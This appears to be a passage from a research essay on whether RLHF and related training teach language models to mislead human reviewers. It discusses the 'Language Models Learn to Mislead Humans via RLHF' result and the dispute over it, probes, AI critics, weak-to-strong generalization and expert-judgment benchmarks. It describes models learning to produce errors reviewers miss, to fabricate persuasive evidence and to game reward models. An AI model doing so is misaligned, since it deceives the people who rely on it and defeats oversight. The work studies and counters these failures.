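Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, didn't help either. An earlier probing method had been nearly perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but Wen and colleagues found that a similar probe did little better than guessing on their own model. Their model may have learned to write programs that passed simple tests without representing internally that they were wrong, leaving no sign of deceit for the probe to detect.

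### A dispute about the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise serious objections to the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the model seldom received enough of the passage to answer the question, because the training program cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 89% of them didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. The reward models received none of the passage.

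Under those conditions, the model usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so there was almost nothing to reward except persuasive writing. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then fixed the version with the general reward model. Both models now saw the full passage, the old Llama model was replaced with a newer one that could read longer texts, and the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. In another run, they reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which may be due to the newer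 model or the prompts.

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with the criticism, Wen's team defends the design. They say that a reward model without the passage imitates real reviewers, who can't check a long article for every answer, and that many developers without large computing budgets also truncate texts. A commenter on LessWrong objects that the original paper presented its set-up as natural and that later papers have cited it as such.

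The critics are right that this wasn't a standard training pipeline and that the paper should have disclosed the truncation. But the reply is partly right about hidden errors, because a reward model that never sees the passage is like a reviewer who never opens the appendix. The question-answering results show what training can do when the reward contains almost no information about the truth, but not how often developers train that way. The repaired version is more encouraging, since a reward model trained on ordinary preferences was good enough to make the answers much more accurate once it was given the evidence.

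Nobody repeated the human study with the repaired model, so we don't know whether its remaining errors were more convincing. Suppose they were, and evaluators approved 70.2% of them instead of 46.7%, as in the original experiment. Evaluators would have approved a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions before training, when 51% of answers were wrong, and to about 20% after training, when 28% were wrong, so better accuracy could slightly outweigh more persuasive errors.

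The programming result has held up better. Truncation affected about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on the programs may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun that experiment. The run that rewarded programs for passing every test is also some evidence against this explanation, because it should have produced misleading programs too if truncation were the main cause. However, the evidence comes from only ten evaluators and one small model.

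*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through instruction training, including RLHF. The trained versions were up to 70% less deceptive in cooperative tasks such as giving nutrition advice, but one large Llama model was 235% more deceptive in a conversation about housing, where deceiving the other party could help it succeed. Instruction training involves much more than RLHF, so the comparison can't show whether RLHF caused these changes, but it suggests that a model can become more honest where raters reward accuracy and less honest elsewhere.

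### From ratings to critiques and edits

Wen and colleagues trained on scores for whole outputs, with no critiques or revisions. They leave open whether more detailed feedback would be more reliable. How far their result applies to training on revisions depends on how the developer uses them.

This inference applies most directly to a penalty on edit distance. If the editor misses a draft's errors, the draft incurs no penalty, so RL rewards the model for making errors that are hard to notice, much as it rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. The inference is nearly as strong when a developer trains a reward model to prefer revisions to drafts and then runs RL against it. The reward model learns which faults reviewers correct, and RL can then train the model to avoid those faults while keeping the ones reviewers don't correct.

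For SFT on a single batch of revisions, the inference is weaker, because the model doesn't search for answers that get past the reviewer. The remaining errors can still be harder to find on average, because editors correct the obvious ones more often. Suppose 100 summaries have wrong conclusions, of which 50 clash visibly with the rest of the text and 50 read smoothly. If editors correct 60% of the clashing conclusions and 20% of the smooth ones, 20 clashing and 40 smooth errors remain. A model that imitates the revisions perfectly makes 40% fewer of these errors, but two-thirds of those it still makes are smooth. The same editors would catch 40% of the errors in the original summaries but only 33% of those in the model's summaries.

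In this example, the number of smooth errors does not increase, whereas RL could produce new ones. If a developer repeatedly collects edits, trains on them and selects the drafts that needed the least editing, the risk of new smooth errors would be somewhere between the two.

Having to write a critique or an edit might also make reviewers check more carefully than giving a verdict does. But Wen's evaluators had to give a reason for each verdict, and their reasons often repeated the model's fabricated evidence. The physicians who edited faulty replies without noticing the fault also give reason for doubt. The same problem seems likely wherever a developer rewards a model for leaving reviewers with nothing to correct, and a milder version seems likely when the model only imitates their corrections.

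### Giving the reviewer help

If reviewers miss errors because they don't know where to look, a model could point the errors out. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of this, reported in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). People who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found 50% more flaws than people who saw none. Some of the summaries contained important but subtle flaws that a person had planted. The critiques raised the share of readers who spotted the planted flaw from 27% to 45%, so more than half still missed it.

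The models also detected more problems than their critiques described. A model could sometimes predict correctly that its answer was flawed without producing a critique that explained the flaw to a person. This gap didn't appear to shrink as models grew. The gap matters for hidden errors because a reviewer can do little with a warning that there is an error somewhere in a long report. The task was fairly easy, since people could evaluate a summary in about ten minutes.

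McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, which gave the researchers known bugs for training and testing the critic. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated flawless, which shows that hidden errors get into training sets and that a critic can find some of them.

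The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints, and settings that made it find more real bugs made it invent more too. People working with the critic wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so in 2024 the person's main contribution was to reject false alarms.

False alarms are tolerable when the reviewer can check them quickly. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries have a wrong conclusion, and a critic flags 8 of those along with 18 of the 90 sound ones. Fewer than a third of its 26 warnings are right. A reviewer who opens a summary's appendix only after a warning still finds 8 errors in 26 appendices, while opening 26 at random would reveal between 2 and 3 on average. But if the reviewer can't understand the appendix, they can't check the warning, and a false one can lead them to change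 a conclusion that was right.

### Training critics on results

These systems are now history, and newer critics learn from what happens when a model follows their advice. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a critic write four critiques of each draft and a second model write five revisions from each critique. A model judge then compared every revision with the draft. The reward for a critique $c$ was the average verdict,

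$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is 1 if the judge preferred revision $j$ to the draft, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it preferred the draft. To reduce bias towards whichever text came first, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders.

Training a small Llama 2 critic on the effects of its critiques raised GPT-4's preference for the revisions from 70.8% to 81.1%. Training the same critic on which critiques looked better reached only 72.3%, so it is better to judge a critique by its effects than by how it reads. Training on effects also improved accuracy on tests with known answers.

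The critic's reward depends on a judge, and judges can miss repairs they couldn't have made themselves. A critique that leads to a smoother opening could therefore receive as high a reward as one that corrects the conclusion. For hidden errors, the reward needs to come from a person or system with access to the correct answer.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) still had trouble when they used such rewards on mathematics problems. When they rewarded the critic for correct revisions, it became too cautious and left many wrong answers alone. When they added a reward for turning wrong answers into right ones, it recommended changes too often and made some right answers wrong. Each time, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

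The extra reward for corrections can lower accuracy. The critic received 1 point when a wrong answer became right and 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. Suppose 70% of drafts are right, and urging a change fixes 30% of the wrong ones but spoils half of the right ones. A critic that always urges a change averages 0.16 points per draft, compared with 0.14 for one that never does, even though its advice lowers accuracy from 70% to 44%.

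Xi and colleagues' solution was to train recognition first. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging whether the draft is right. The second stage adds a reward for correct revisions, keeps the reward for recognition, and penalizes drift from the first-stage critic. They report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on others for a 7-billion-parameter model. The gains on other tasks are encouraging because a critic is most useful where there is no answer key, but those tasks also had known answers.

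Researchers have also tried changing the judgment instead of adding a critic. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports the result given in its title; RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human rater. *RLHS* (2025) uses simulated hindsight, in which the evaluator sees a simulation of what happened after someone relied on the answer. Someone who budgets based on a wrong conclusion may discover the mistake without opening the appendix. Hindsight helps only when the consequences arrive soon enough or the simulator predicts them correctly.

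### Learning more than the supervisor knows

When nobody can find an error, we can only hope that the model learns what its supervisors intended rather than copying their mistakes. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistakes. The weak model represented human supervisors, and the strong model represented a future system that knows more than they do.

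They measured the result by the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied all of the supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

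On language tasks such as answering questions, a GPT-4-level student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a loss term that favored the student's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer. Of the three kinds of task tested (the third was chess puzzles), this one is the closest to learning from revisions and drafts, so the good results on language tasks may not carry over.

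A student can also score well while copying the errors that matter most here. Suppose a supervisor gets 40 of 100 labels wrong, 30 through random slips and 10 because it never reads the appendix. A student that avoids the slips but copies the other 10 errors scores 90%. If the ceiling is 100%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap between the supervisor's 60% and the ceiling without correcting any of the errors caused by skipping the appendix.

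Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur explained why students correct some mistakes and copy others in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Write $f^*$ for the truth, $f_w$ for the supervisor's labels and $f_s$ for the student's predictions, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two of them. Suppose the student can choose from a set of functions that includes the truth and the average of any two of its members, and picks the one closest to the labels. Then

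$$d(f_s,f^*)\;\le\;d(f_w,f^*)-d(f_s,f_w).$$

The student is guaranteed to improve on its supervisor by at least as much as its predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. It can't reproduce random slips, because nothing in the text predicts them. But if the supervisor always ignores the appendix, the student can easily learn that rule and may reproduce the resulting mistakes exactly, in which case the guaranteed improvement is zero. This gives researchers a measurable version of the problem in which a reporter model outputs what a person would believe instead of what is true.

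Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors, which is encouraging, but they warned that human errors may be unusually easy to imitate because models have read so much human writing. The extra term in the loss can help a student resist such errors if the student is already confident and correct, but it reinforces the mistake if the student is confidently wrong.

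Yang and colleagues later found less reassuring results in *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), where they gave students a second goal that conflicted with what the supervisor was teaching. The students tended to give up the intended behaviour in cases the supervisor knew little about, and did so more as the difference in ability grew. An average score wouldn't reveal this pattern. More recently, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a study that used weak-to-strong supervision to test whether language models can do alignment research themselves.

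All these experiments use labels, whereas a revision gives the student the supervisor's own words to imitate. A student can reject a wrong label by choosing the other one, but to reject a wrong conclusion in a revised summary, it has to write a conclusion that appears nowhere in its training example. Weak-to-strong results are therefore probably a better guide to learning from preferences than to SFT on revisions.

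### Judgments without an answer key

In some fields the best available standard is expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would rate higher. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

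At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only preferences held with strong confidence, agreement reached 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. With more time and a colleague's help, the researchers corrected at least some of the misreadings, as a reviewer of a long report might. The team also dropped pairs with close scores, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%.

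The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. The margin of error is about 10 points, so it may have been only slightly better than guessing. Almost every other model scored too close to 50% to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

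General ability doesn't seem to be enough for these judgments. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so it can't reliably rank the models, but none of them could have replaced expert reviewers for this task.

The test may also be too hard for both the researchers and the models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubts that either group had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers can also agree with each other and be wrong. If all four overlook the same flaw in a proposal, the answer key contains their mistake, and a model that notices the flaw loses a point.

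Some research judgments are easier to check because experiments can test them. If reviewers predict which of two training methods will produce the more accurate model, a developer can try both and correct the training data afterwards. But many safety proposals concern the risks of systems that don't exist yet, so corrections could come too late to help train the models that need them.
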